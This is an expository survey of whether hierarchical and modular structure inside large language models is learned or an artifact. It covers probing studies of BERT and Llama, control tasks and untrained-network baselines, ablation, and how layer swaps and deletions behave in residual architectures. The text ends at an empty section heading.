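# Hierarchical and modular organisation inside large language models, and how much of it is an artifact

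## What hierarchy and modules mean inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Engineers choose the network's shape and the training procedure, but nobody writes down its internal organisation. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, through small repeated adjustments that improve the predictions. Designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

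Researchers who examine trained models report finding simple properties in early layers and complex ones in later layers, general concepts arranged above specific ones, and groups of neurons that serve one kind of task. This order resembles the way linguists describe sentences and neuroscientists describe brains, which makes the findings attractive but also a little suspect. The order may come from training, but it could also come from the construction of the network, the statistics of ordinary text, or the methods researchers use to study the models.

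### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. The vector has hundreds of entries, or dimensions, in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

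$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ stands for the vectors of all the tokens as they reach layer $l$, and $f_l$ for what that layer computes. The final vectors are therefore the embeddings plus the sum of what each layer computes. A later layer can remove earlier information only by adding its negative. After the last layer, a matrix turns each vector into a score for every possible next token.

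The first step in a layer is attention, which moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head selects earlier tokens, takes some information from their vectors and adds it to the current token's vector. For example, in the text "The keys to the old cabinet", a head can bring the information that the subject is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model predicts whether "is" or "are" comes next.

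The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token separately, using units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons have to share those dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

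Every layer of a standard transformer has this same form, though the weights differ from layer to layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers and Llama-3.2-3b has 28, and no engineer assigns grammar to layer 5 or arithmetic to layer 20. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that standard models have no built-in modules (mixture-of-experts models, which contain separate expert networks, are the exception) and that training does not penalize the number of active neurons. The design does fix the order in which layers run and makes each layer add its output to its input. Both features constrain any such stack of layers, trained or not.

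### Four claims that share a vocabulary

Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks*, count at least four uses of "hierarchy" in work on the primate visual system, from a sequence of connections to a gradient of features, and recommend more specific terms. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* describes a use that covers both the anatomical order in which brain areas feed one another and a ranking of those areas by the information they represent (area V4 stands above area V1 because it represents colour categories, and V1 only wavelength). Anatomists had to discover the order of connections in the brain, but engineers chose the order of layers in a transformer, so only a claim about the information in those layers can be a finding. The order of the layers is easy to mistake for a ranking by information, because every diagram of the network already has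 a bottom and a top.

Work on language models makes four claims that need separate names.

Depth ordering is the claim that a model processes simpler information in earlier layers and more complex information in later ones. Test items from Bogdan's *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) illustrate the idea. Judging whether an apple is edible involves one item, judging whether a church and an organ belong together involves a relation between two items, and judging whether "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" is a valid analogy involves a relation between relations. If depth ordering holds, these properties become readable in that order. A property is usually called readable if a probe, a small model trained on the language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), can predict that property.

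Tree encoding is the claim that a model's activations encode the nested structure of a sentence, so that one can recover from them which word each word depends on. In "The keys to the old cabinet are rusty", for example, the verb belongs with "keys" and not with the adjacent "cabinet", because "to the old cabinet" sits inside a larger phrase. A single layer could hold the whole tree, so tree encoding does not require depth ordering.

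A concept taxonomy is a systematic relation between the vectors for general and specific concepts. For example, the vectors for "robin" and "eagle" would share a component that the vector for "trout" lacks, and all three would share another that the vector for "hammer" lacks. The embeddings could already have this structure before any layer has run.

A module is a group of components that matters much more for one family of tasks than for others. Han and colleagues use pairs of nearly identical problems to look for modules, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, or a phrase about "the key" and the same phrase about "the keys". They estimate each neuron's contribution by multiplying the change in its activity between the two versions by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. They keep the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measure the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons the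 tasks share divided by the number that appear in either. If there are modules, addition should share many neurons with logic problems and few with subject-verb agreement.

That definition is based on function, but network scientists usually define modules by wiring. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind*, for example, describes modules in the brain as groups of densely connected nodes with sparse connections to the rest. The wiring definition fits a transformer badly because every neuron reads from and writes to the same residual stream.

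Tree encoding and concept taxonomies concern what a model's activations represent, while depth ordering and modules concern how the model itself is organised. A parse tree describes a sentence, and a taxonomy describes relations among concepts, regardless of the network's structure. Finding parse trees in a model's activations therefore does not show that the model is itself hierarchical, though such findings are easy to read that way.

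### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) ties hierarchy to modularity. It defines a hierarchy as a system of interrelated subsystems, each of which is also hierarchic, down to some lowest level. A hierarchy in this sense doesn't need a chain of command. Simon uses the term "formal hierarchy" for those that have one.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room even out in a few hours, but the whole building takes days to settle. Suppose $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of difference. In a table of these rates, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large values lie in square blocks along the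 diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small $\epsilon$. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, a room affects the others only through its average temperature, so one temperature per room is enough to describe how the rooms interact.

Modules are the blocks, and a system is hierarchical when its blocks contain smaller blocks. A system can therefore be modular without being hierarchical, if all its blocks are at a single level. In a language model, tasks take the place of cubicles, and the share of important neurons that two tasks have in common takes the place of heat flow. If addition tasks form a block, and that block sits with logic and code inside a larger block for formal reasoning, the model has nested modules. The ordering of layers by depth hardly fits this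 scheme, because a stack of layers is a chain, and Simon treats chains of identical units, such as nylon, as a limiting case of hierarchy.

Herbert Simon expected hierarchies in nature because complex systems form faster from stable subassemblies. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts, and any unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker is interrupted. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred at each part, the watchmaker who builds each watch in one go takes about four thousand times as long as the one who uses stable subassemblies of ten. The argument applies only loosely to language models, because training adjusts all the weights together and there are no unfinished assemblies to fall apart.

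Simon left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it appears hierarchic because they don't observe the parts that aren't. The same doubt applies to hierarchical clustering of neurons, because the algorithm returns a tree whatever data it gets.

### What counts as an artifact

An artifact is a pattern that looks like learned organisation but that the architecture, the dimension of the space or the measuring method can produce on its own.

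Researchers can run a full analysis on a machine learning system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) names this problem after a standard cautionary tale from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

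People often also call a pattern an artifact when the model learned it but the architecture shaped it. Suppose depth ordering is absent from untrained networks and appears during training, but only because a single layer can do so little that any stack of layers would have to spread a hard computation over several of them. The model learned this ordering and relies on it, so it is not an artifact in the strict sense, although the architecture explains its form and it tells us less about language than one might have hoped. The distinction matters in practice because an untrained network can expose an artifact but can't show whether the architecture shaped a learned pattern. Testing that requires changing the architecture and training again.

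### Rival sources and the controls that test them

A null baseline is the same measurement repeated in a case where the claimed structure cannot exist. The right baseline depends on where the pattern would come from if the rival explanation were true.

If the suspect is the architecture, the control is an untrained network. This is less simple than it sounds, as the variants in Heap, Lawson and colleagues' *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) illustrate. One can take the weights as they stood before the first training step. One can also replace the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which keeps their overall scale. And one can randomise the layers but keep the trained embeddings, which separates what the layers compute from what the embedding table already contains. (They built these controls for sparse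 autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained model, for example the accuracy of a probe, and repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks to get the scores $T_{\text{null}}^{(b)}$. Then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

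With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, a little under 0.05. The size of the trained model's advantage also matters, and it should be measured against the random networks rather than against guessing, because a layer with random weights still passes on a scrambled version of the word it received, and the word alone is often enough to tell whether it is a noun.

A flexible probe may learn a task mostly from its own training examples, so its accuracy may reveal little about the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by also training the probe on random labels. It gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. For parse trees, it randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe can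 do well on such a task only by memorising. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this method because the random task is nothing like language, since no word is ambiguous, and because a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it nearly as well as possible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the score on the random task depends on the representation as well as on the probe. That seems right, because the probe must identify a word from the activations before it can recall the word's random tag. A careful study therefore needs the untrained network as well as shuffled labels.

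The effects of data statistics are harder to isolate. Robins and eagles both appear in sentences about wings and nests, so any method that tracks which words occur together will place them close together. Problems about physical objects also share a vocabulary, as do problems about people's feelings, so tasks might use the same neurons because they share a topic, without sharing any reasoning. Comparing against an untrained network does not rule this out, because the pattern is learned. The control is a simpler model trained on the same data. The simplest is the zero-layer transformer that Elhage and colleagues describe, which embeds a token and predicts the next one directly. It can at best learn which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If a taxonomy of concepts appears even in this model, many layers of processing are not needed to explain it.

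That leaves physical limits, such as the width of the stream or the number of neurons, and in brains, limits on energy and wiring. A model with too few dimensions may have to pack related concepts together, even if another arrangement would suit the task better. The only way to test whether a limit is responsible is to retrain the model with that limit changed, for example with a wider stream and everything else the same. Retraining is expensive, so researchers tend to use small models. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) studies why modules form, using a model of 410 million parameters trained from scratch and measured at every step.

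Even a result that beats its baseline may have more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small network that copies its input to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either node alone accounts for the behaviour. Researchers often test a component by ablation, which means removing or replacing its activity. Someone who ablates only one of the nodes at a time will find that the output doesn't change, and may conclude that neither matters. This is a particular problem for claims about modules, which rely heavily on ablation.

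| Claim | Rival explanation | Deciding control |
|---|---|---|
| Depth ordering | Any stack of layers that add to a stream changes the activations step by step | Same measurement on an untrained network |
| Depth ordering | Learned, but only because one layer can do so little | Retraining with a different depth or different connections |
| Tree encoding | The probe learns to parse from its own training labels | Shuffled labels |
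| Tree encoding | Word identity alone predicts most of the attachments | Simpler model trained on the same data, plus an untrained network with trained embeddings |
| Concept taxonomy | In a space of many dimensions, arbitrary groups of vectors can pass the geometric test | Shuffled concept labels |
| Concept taxonomy | Related words occur in similar contexts | Simpler model trained on the same data |
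| Modules | Tasks in one family share vocabulary | Simpler model trained on the same data |
| Modules | Limited width or a cost on activity forces neurons to specialise | Retraining with the limit or cost changed |

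## What probes find from layer to layer

To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through a finished language model, keep its weights fixed, and save the activations at one layer. Suppose $h$ is the vector for a word and the labels are parts of speech. The simplest probe computes a score for every label at once,

$$s = Wh + b$$

and predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on texts that it did not see in training, and a fresh probe for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. If the property is a quantity, such as how deeply a word sits in a parse tree, the probe predicts a number, and the usual measure is the correlation between the predicted and the true values.

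These curves are the main evidence for depth ordering. A curve's peak marks the layer where one kind of probe does best on one set of texts, which is not necessarily where the model does the corresponding work. The result depends a good deal on both the probe and the texts.

### The pipeline in BERT

The standard example is BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so its attention heads can use later words as well as earlier ones. Before such models, engineers often built language software as a pipeline of separate programs. One labelled parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same person. Tenney, Das and Pavlick looked for the same sequence inside BERT in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019).

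They trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Each probe saw only the vectors of the words it had to label, so anything it learned about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. Because information can spread over several layers, each probe received a weighted mix of all layers from 0 (the embeddings) up to some layer $\ell$. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

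where $P^{(\ell)}$ is the probe that sees layers 0 to $\ell$. The average layer, weighted by these gains, is the task's expected layer:

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

For example, if a probe scores 60 on the embeddings alone and 80, 85 and 90 after one, two and three layers, the gains are 20, 5 and 5, and the expected layer is (20 + 10 + 15)/30 = 1.5. As a second measure, they gave a probe all the layers together and checked which ones it weighted most heavily.

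In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures gave the textbook order: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version gave roughly the same order, with each task at about the same relative depth.

The probes showed the order of the tasks more clearly than the layers where each one happens. The probes improved most as layers 1 to 7 were added, but those with access to every layer put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many of the labels and only the harder examples need later layers. The expected layer also excludes whatever a probe can already do at layer 0. For parts of speech, the embeddings alone give the right tag 89% of the time, so the finding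 that BERT handles them early is about only the remaining 11% of words.

Individual sentences often broke the order. In Tenney and colleagues' layer-by-layer traces for "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first label "toronto" as a place. They identify it as the object of "smoked" by layer 2 or 3, and relabel it as an organisation (the sports team) between layers 3 and 7. A pipeline would have determined the type of name before the semantic role.

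Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the analysis with seven tasks on the 12-layer BERT. They confirmed the measurements but disputed the explanation. They suspected that the cause was context length, the distance between the first and last tokens that a label depends on. For instance, names are usually short, while a verb can be far from its subject.

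Dependencies had a lower expected layer than names in every length group. But the order reversed if all the dependencies in the test set spanned nine tokens or more and all the names spanned three to five. This kind of reversal, called Simpson's paradox, can happen when averages weight the groups differently. Choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

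That number exaggerates the problem, because it includes mixes that no ordinary test set would have. Slobodkin and colleagues got a better measure by giving two tasks the same realistic mix of lengths. The gap between one pair of tasks shrank by 86%, the gap between another pair grew by more than a whole layer, and some pairs reversed order. A single attention head can reach any word in the sentence, so the architecture doesn't force BERT to leave long spans to later layers. It probably learned to do so. Some ordering by depth remains, but part of the apparent ordering by linguistic level is due to span length.

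### Parse trees as distances

The pipeline probes label words and phrases one or two at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for tree encoding, with the parse tree of a whole sentence in the vectors of a single layer. Their structural probe learns a matrix $B$ and defines the distance between words $i$ and $j$ as a squared length:

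$$d(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring this as close as possible to the number of steps between the two words in the parse tree.

Take the sentence "dogs chase cats". Both nouns attach to the verb, so each noun is one step from "chase", and the nouns are two steps from each other. Suppose the vectors at some layer have three entries:

$$h_{\text{dogs}} = (1, 0, 3), \quad h_{\text{chase}} = (0, 0, 0), \quad h_{\text{cats}} = (0, 1, 3)$$

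The third entry separates nouns from verbs. Between these raw vectors, the squared distance is 10 from either noun to the verb and only 2 between the nouns, which is the wrong way round. Now let $B$ keep the first two entries and drop the third:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $B(h_{\text{dogs}} - h_{\text{cats}}) = (1, -1)$, which has a squared length of 2, and each noun lies at a squared distance of 1 from the verb. All three squared distances match the path lengths in the tree. A related probe uses the squared length of $Bh$ as the word's depth in the tree, which here gives 0 for the verb and 1 for each noun.

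The squaring matters because ordinary distances can't represent a word with three dependents. Each dependent would have to lie one unit from the head and two units from the other dependents. That would put every pair on exactly opposite sides of the head, which is impossible with three points. With squared distances, the dependents only need to lie in perpendicular directions from the head.

Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier model that does not use the transformer design, but not for their baselines. They recovered a parse by linking the words that lie closest together after the transformation, then compared the links with those of a human parse (*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*). Oliver's Notes, a website with an introduction to the method, reports that 79.8% of links were correct at layer 7 of the 12-layer BERT and 82.5% at layer 15 of the 24-layer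 version, both a little past the middle. Linking the nearest words always produces a tree, so only the match with human parses counts as evidence. Some of that match is easy to get, since a word like "the" nearly always attaches to a noun just after it.

### What the probe and the untrained network contribute

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) notes that a probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without detecting anything about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang used random tags to measure this kind of memorising. On parts of speech, they found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, meaning less prone to memorising. On dependencies, the neural networks were more accurate. Changes to their design could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout,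 the most popular way of restraining them, often did not help. The more recent studies described below use linear probes.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* calculates the best possible score on the random tags. A probe that only memorises each word's tag can fail only on words absent from its training texts, and it can get some of those right by guessing the most common tag. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers a fifth of them, the probe gets 96% of the random tags right. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real tags would then have a selectivity of one point, even if the activations contained a lot of grammatical information.

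One way around this is to measure description length instead of accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise needs a long description, however accurate it becomes, so researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity first.

These corrections concern the probe and don't settle what the language model learned. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property, which seems too strong a conclusion without an untrained network for comparison. The score on random tags also varies with the network, and was much lower on a random network than on a trained one for all three probing methods that *Probing via Prompting* tested. This especially affects curves over depth. If word identity fades in later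 layers, the score on random tags falls, and selectivity can rise even though the model has added no information about grammar.

In their study of the BERT pipeline, Tenney and colleagues used the trained embeddings as the baseline. This shows how much the layers add, but layers with random weights would also mix information between words and might produce some of the same gain.

### A second peak in a larger model

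Bogdan applied the same kind of probing to two Llama models from Meta, one with 3 billion parameters and 28 layers and one with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. For single items, the models read two-word texts such as "An apple", and probes predicted which of 20 common properties each of 300 objects had. For relations, the main set paired objects with scenes, such as a tractor on a farm or a poker table in a prison, and volunteers had rated how likely each object was to be there. The last set came from fifty analogies. In the hardest version, the invalid analogies had their last two nouns switched ("Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg"), so that each half still made sense by itself.

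In the smaller model, single items were most readable in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. Grammar, which should come first on the usual account, gave mixed results. The difference between past, present and future was most readable in layers 3 to 5, but the difference between simple and perfect tenses became more readable until layer 14 and remained readable after that.

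Part of this order is unavoidable. At layer 0 the vector for "organ" contains nothing about "church", so no probe on that vector can tell whether the two belong together. Any transformer, trained or random, has to mix information from the two words before a probe can read their relation. The length of the delay is therefore more informative than the order itself, but Bogdan does not include an untrained Llama, which would show how much of the delay comes from mixing alone.

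The analogies are also longer than the two-word texts, so context length is again a problem. In one of the experiments, Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after each text and trained the probes on the last word of the filler. The same properties then peaked in much deeper layers, although they were no more abstract than before.

In the larger model, relations and analogies were most readable in layers 12 to 16, became less so, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. The second peak lies 31 to 41% of the way through the network, close to where relations peak in the smaller model (29 to 43%). The first peak has no counterpart in the smaller model, so the larger model does not simply stretch the same pattern over more layers. Bogdan suggests that large models may run two hierarchies, one for the current phrase and one for the wider text, or that they may revise an early interpretation of the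 local text with information from elsewhere, but calls both ideas speculative.

In the larger model's later layers, the output of attention also expressed these properties strongly in one layer and weakly in the next, and the strong layers tended to be the same across experiments. The smaller model zigzagged too, but differently in each experiment. A steady climb in abstraction would produce neither the second peak nor the zigzag. It is less certain that size is the cause, because only two models were compared and the larger one had also been trained to follow instructions.

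Researchers use a similar procedure to compare layers with the brain. They record brain activity while people listen to or read a text, then train a linear model to predict the recordings, instead of labels, from each layer's activations. They note which layer best predicts each brain region. If earlier layers best predict regions that respond to sounds and single words, and later layers best predict regions that respond to whole sentences, the model and the brain appear to share a hierarchy. But later layers and regions that respond to sentences both combine information from more words, and this alone could produce some of the match. Researchers therefore need to test an untrained transformer and control for context length at least as much here as in the BERT pipeline.

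### From readable to used

More recent studies combine probes with ablation to test whether a model depends on the information a probe can read. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, gave models a text drawing of a binary tree with three or seven numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes with a third node to visit afterwards. They collected the activations at the node numbers in the final answer and kept only the 10 directions in which these varied most. One linear probe then predicted the distance between two nodes in the tree, and another predicted the depth of each node.

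The largest reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) had 14 billion parameters and solved 88.5% of the problems, while no ordinary chat model solved more than 18%. In that reasoning model, the probes read distance and depth best around layers 25 to 35. The mean squared error for distance was 0.40, against 1.23 in the smallest reasoning model. Depth was much harder to read, with a correlation of only 0.37 at the best layer, slightly below the smaller models' 0.39 and 0.42. The distance probe also worked on larger trees not seen in training, but the depth probe generalised to them only weakly.

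The distance probe may have detected only the position of each number in the written answer. On a shortest path, two nodes three places apart in the answer are always three steps apart in the tree, so such a probe would get every single-path problem right and carry over to larger trees. It would also do better on correct answers than on incorrect ones, as the distance probe did, because a wrong path can break the match between position and distance. The baseline that Dawes and colleagues used does not rule this out, because it shuffles the nodes, which also breaks the match. A probe given only the positions would be a more informative comparison.

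For the ablation, the researchers removed six directions at layer 31, five from the distance probe and one from the depth probe, and reran the model on the problems it had solved. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six directions of greatest variance in the model's written reasoning, and somewhat less than when they removed the six of greatest variance at the node numbers. The model's accuracy clearly depends on something in these directions. But the directions came from among the 10 with the greatest variance, and removing that much of a vector is likely to lower accuracy whatever the directions encode.

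The evidence was weaker on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. These problems come without a tree, so another language model judged which earlier steps each step of a solution depended on. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Removing the distance directions lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on problems the model had solved, about twice as much as removing random ones. In a chat model of the same size, accuracy fell by 33.8 points, against 6.2 for random directions, although its correlation for distance was slightly lower. Dawes and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat model is more fragile, not that it represents the structure better. On a separate test about common ancestors in trees, the reasoning model got almost half of its previously correct answers wrong, but it also corrected some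 earlier mistakes, and its overall accuracy stayed at 40%.

Ablations are easier to interpret in a task where researchers know what the model has to compute. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on nested brackets such as `([{}])`. To choose the right closing bracket, a model needs to know the type of the last bracket still open, called the top of the stack. Two other properties describe the nesting. Depth is the number of open brackets (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example), and tree distance is the distance between brackets in the corresponding tree.

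Depth was readable with a correlation of 0.67 and distance with 0.35, and a linear probe identified the top of the stack without error. Yet removing the two main distance directions from the residual stream did not affect accuracy on brackets that close at least 10 positions after they open, while removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 percentage points. Removing the depth directions had no effect either. Accuracy fell by 97 points when Sharma and colleagues blocked the one link through which second-layer attention reads the matching bracket, and by 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. The top-of-stack direction also mattered far less in the stream than this link, despite the probe's perfect accuracy.

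Sharma and colleagues accept that attention probably does use depth and distance to find the correct bracket. In a further experiment, they removed the probe directions from the vectors that attention compares to select a token. Attention to the correct bracket, normally close to 1, fell by about 0.8. The two experiments may differ because the probes read the stream after the second layer, when attention has already retrieved the relevant information. The attention result would be firmer with a comparison against random directions, given how much damage those did in the stream.

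The layer that found the matching bracket also varied between training runs. In one run it was the first layer instead of the second, with comparable accuracy. Sharma and colleagues saw something similar with simple English sentences in which a verb had to agree with a distant subject. Three of four models retrieved the subject's number in the second layer, and the fourth relied partly on the first. In each case the task and architecture were the same across runs, so only the random starting weights and the order of training could account for the difference. Models this small may not be a good guide to large ones.

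If a probe can read a property at some layer, the information is available there in a form simple enough for that probe. To show that training put it there, the curve of probe accuracy across layers has to differ from that of an untrained network on texts of matched length, and the published evidence for depth ordering mostly lacks that comparison. Even with it, the curve can't show where the computation happens, because the model may use the information at an earlier layer, access it by another route, or never use it. A probe that fails may also be too weak, as Tenney and colleagues cautioned about the BERT pipeline. Deleting or swapping layers is an easier way to test whether a model needs them in a particular order.

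## What the layer stack imposes, and what deleting and swapping layers shows

Deleting or swapping layers in a trained model takes only a few lines of code, but the results are harder to interpret because a stack of layers with random weights would also show some order and some tolerance of damage. The equation for the residual stream shows roughly how much of each to expect.

### The order that a two-step question forces

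Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give models prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Suppose a model answers by identifying the spider and then recalling how many legs spiders have. One layer, $i$, writes "spider" into the stream, and another, $j$, reads it and writes "eight". The only input to layer $j$ is

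$$x_j = x_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{j-1} f_k(x_k)$$

which contains the embeddings and the outputs of earlier layers. So $i$ has to be smaller than $j$, and no training can change that. The closest the two steps can come is a single layer whose MLP runs after its attention.

This constraint allows the two steps to happen at layers 3 and 4 or at layers 10 and 50, and results that don't depend on each other can come in any order. It also disappears if the model skips the intermediate step. The model might have memorised that "legs" and "spins webs" go with "eight". Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes a subtler shortcut in his part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For the capital of the country that makes champagne, the vector for "Paris" may be close to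 a general French direction plus a direction for capital cities. Layers could add those two parts in either order without ever computing "France". A model that writes out its reasoning also avoids the constraint, because each written result comes back as a token at layer 0.

If a model takes the steps of a calculation, they will appear inside it in the right order, so the informative finding is that it takes those steps at all.

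In any transformer, a layer's influence on later tokens also has to run out towards the top of the stack. Attention in layer $l+1$ reads what layer $l$ wrote at earlier tokens, so a layer can affect later tokens only through the layers above it. The last layer has none above it, so its output at one token reaches the next only through the word the model picks.

### Small updates and the effect of a swap

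Each layer adds to the stream and leaves the old contents in place, so the stream looks similar before and after. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If an update is perpendicular to the stream and a tenth as long, the similarity is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.995$$

Even when a layer adds an orthogonal update half as long as the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after is 0.89. Any method that groups layers by similarity will therefore tend to put neighbours together, so runs of similar layers are weak evidence of stages. Clear boundaries require more than similarity between neighbours, such as a few layers that change the stream much more than the rest do.

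The view of layers as small corrections comes from image recognition, where residual networks (ResNets) use the same additive design. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) traces this view to two 2016 papers. Veit and colleagues found that ResNets withstand the deletion of layers, while comparable networks without the additive connections do not. In those networks, each layer's output replaces its input, so deleting a layer removes the only path through the network at that point. The ResNets' robustness supports a proposal by Greff and colleagues that adjacent ResNet layers encode fundamentally similar representations.

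Swapping is gentler than deleting. Let $f$ and $g$ be the updates of two neighbouring layers. The two possible orders give

$$x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$$

For a small update, $g(x + f(x))$ is close to $g(x) + J_g f(x)$. Here $J_g$ is the Jacobian of $g$, the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. Subtracting the second order from the first leaves approximately

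$$J_g f - J_f g$$

Each term multiplies one layer's update by the other layer's sensitivity. If both are small, their product is much smaller, so it is a second-order effect.

Take $f(x) = 0.1x^2$ and $g(x) = 0.1x$, starting from $x = 1$. With $f$ first, $x$ becomes 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and then 1.1 + 0.11 = 1.210. With $g$ first, it becomes 1.1 and then 1.1 + 0.121 = 1.221. The formula predicts a difference of 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.01, and the exact value is −0.011. Deleting either function leaves 1.1, which is 0.11 below the result with $f$ first, so deletion does ten times as much damage as the swap. Halving both functions reduces the damage from deletion to about half (0.0525) and the damage from the swap to about a quarter (0.0026).

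A trained model may therefore tolerate swaps just because its layers make small updates. The tolerance doesn't show that the two layers have interchangeable jobs, or that their order never matters. If one layer writes "spider" and the next one reads it, swapping them could ruin the answer about legs and still hardly affect an average over a million tokens of ordinary text.

### Why later updates count for less

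In most current models, each block (the attention or the MLP of a layer) normalises its input, rescaling it to a standard length, and then adds its output to the stream, which is not rescaled. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that before training, every block's output has the same expected length because every normalised input does. The stream gets longer with each addition, so each new output is a smaller share of it.

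If the updates point in unrelated directions, a stream that starts at length 1 has a length of about $\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ updates of length 1. The fourth update is then half as long as the stream it joins, the 25th a fifth and the 100th a tenth. Training could make up for this with larger weights in later layers, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Normalisation also makes later blocks less sensitive to any single earlier update. If a block divides its input by 10, an update of length 1 changes the normalised input by only 0.1. Both terms in the swap formula therefore shrink with depth. Even with random weights, the early layers would seem to matter most and the later ones nearly interchangeable. But the decline would be smooth, steep over the first few layers and almost flat in the middle of a deep model, so an abrupt change halfway up must have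 some other cause.

### Deletion and swapping in trained models

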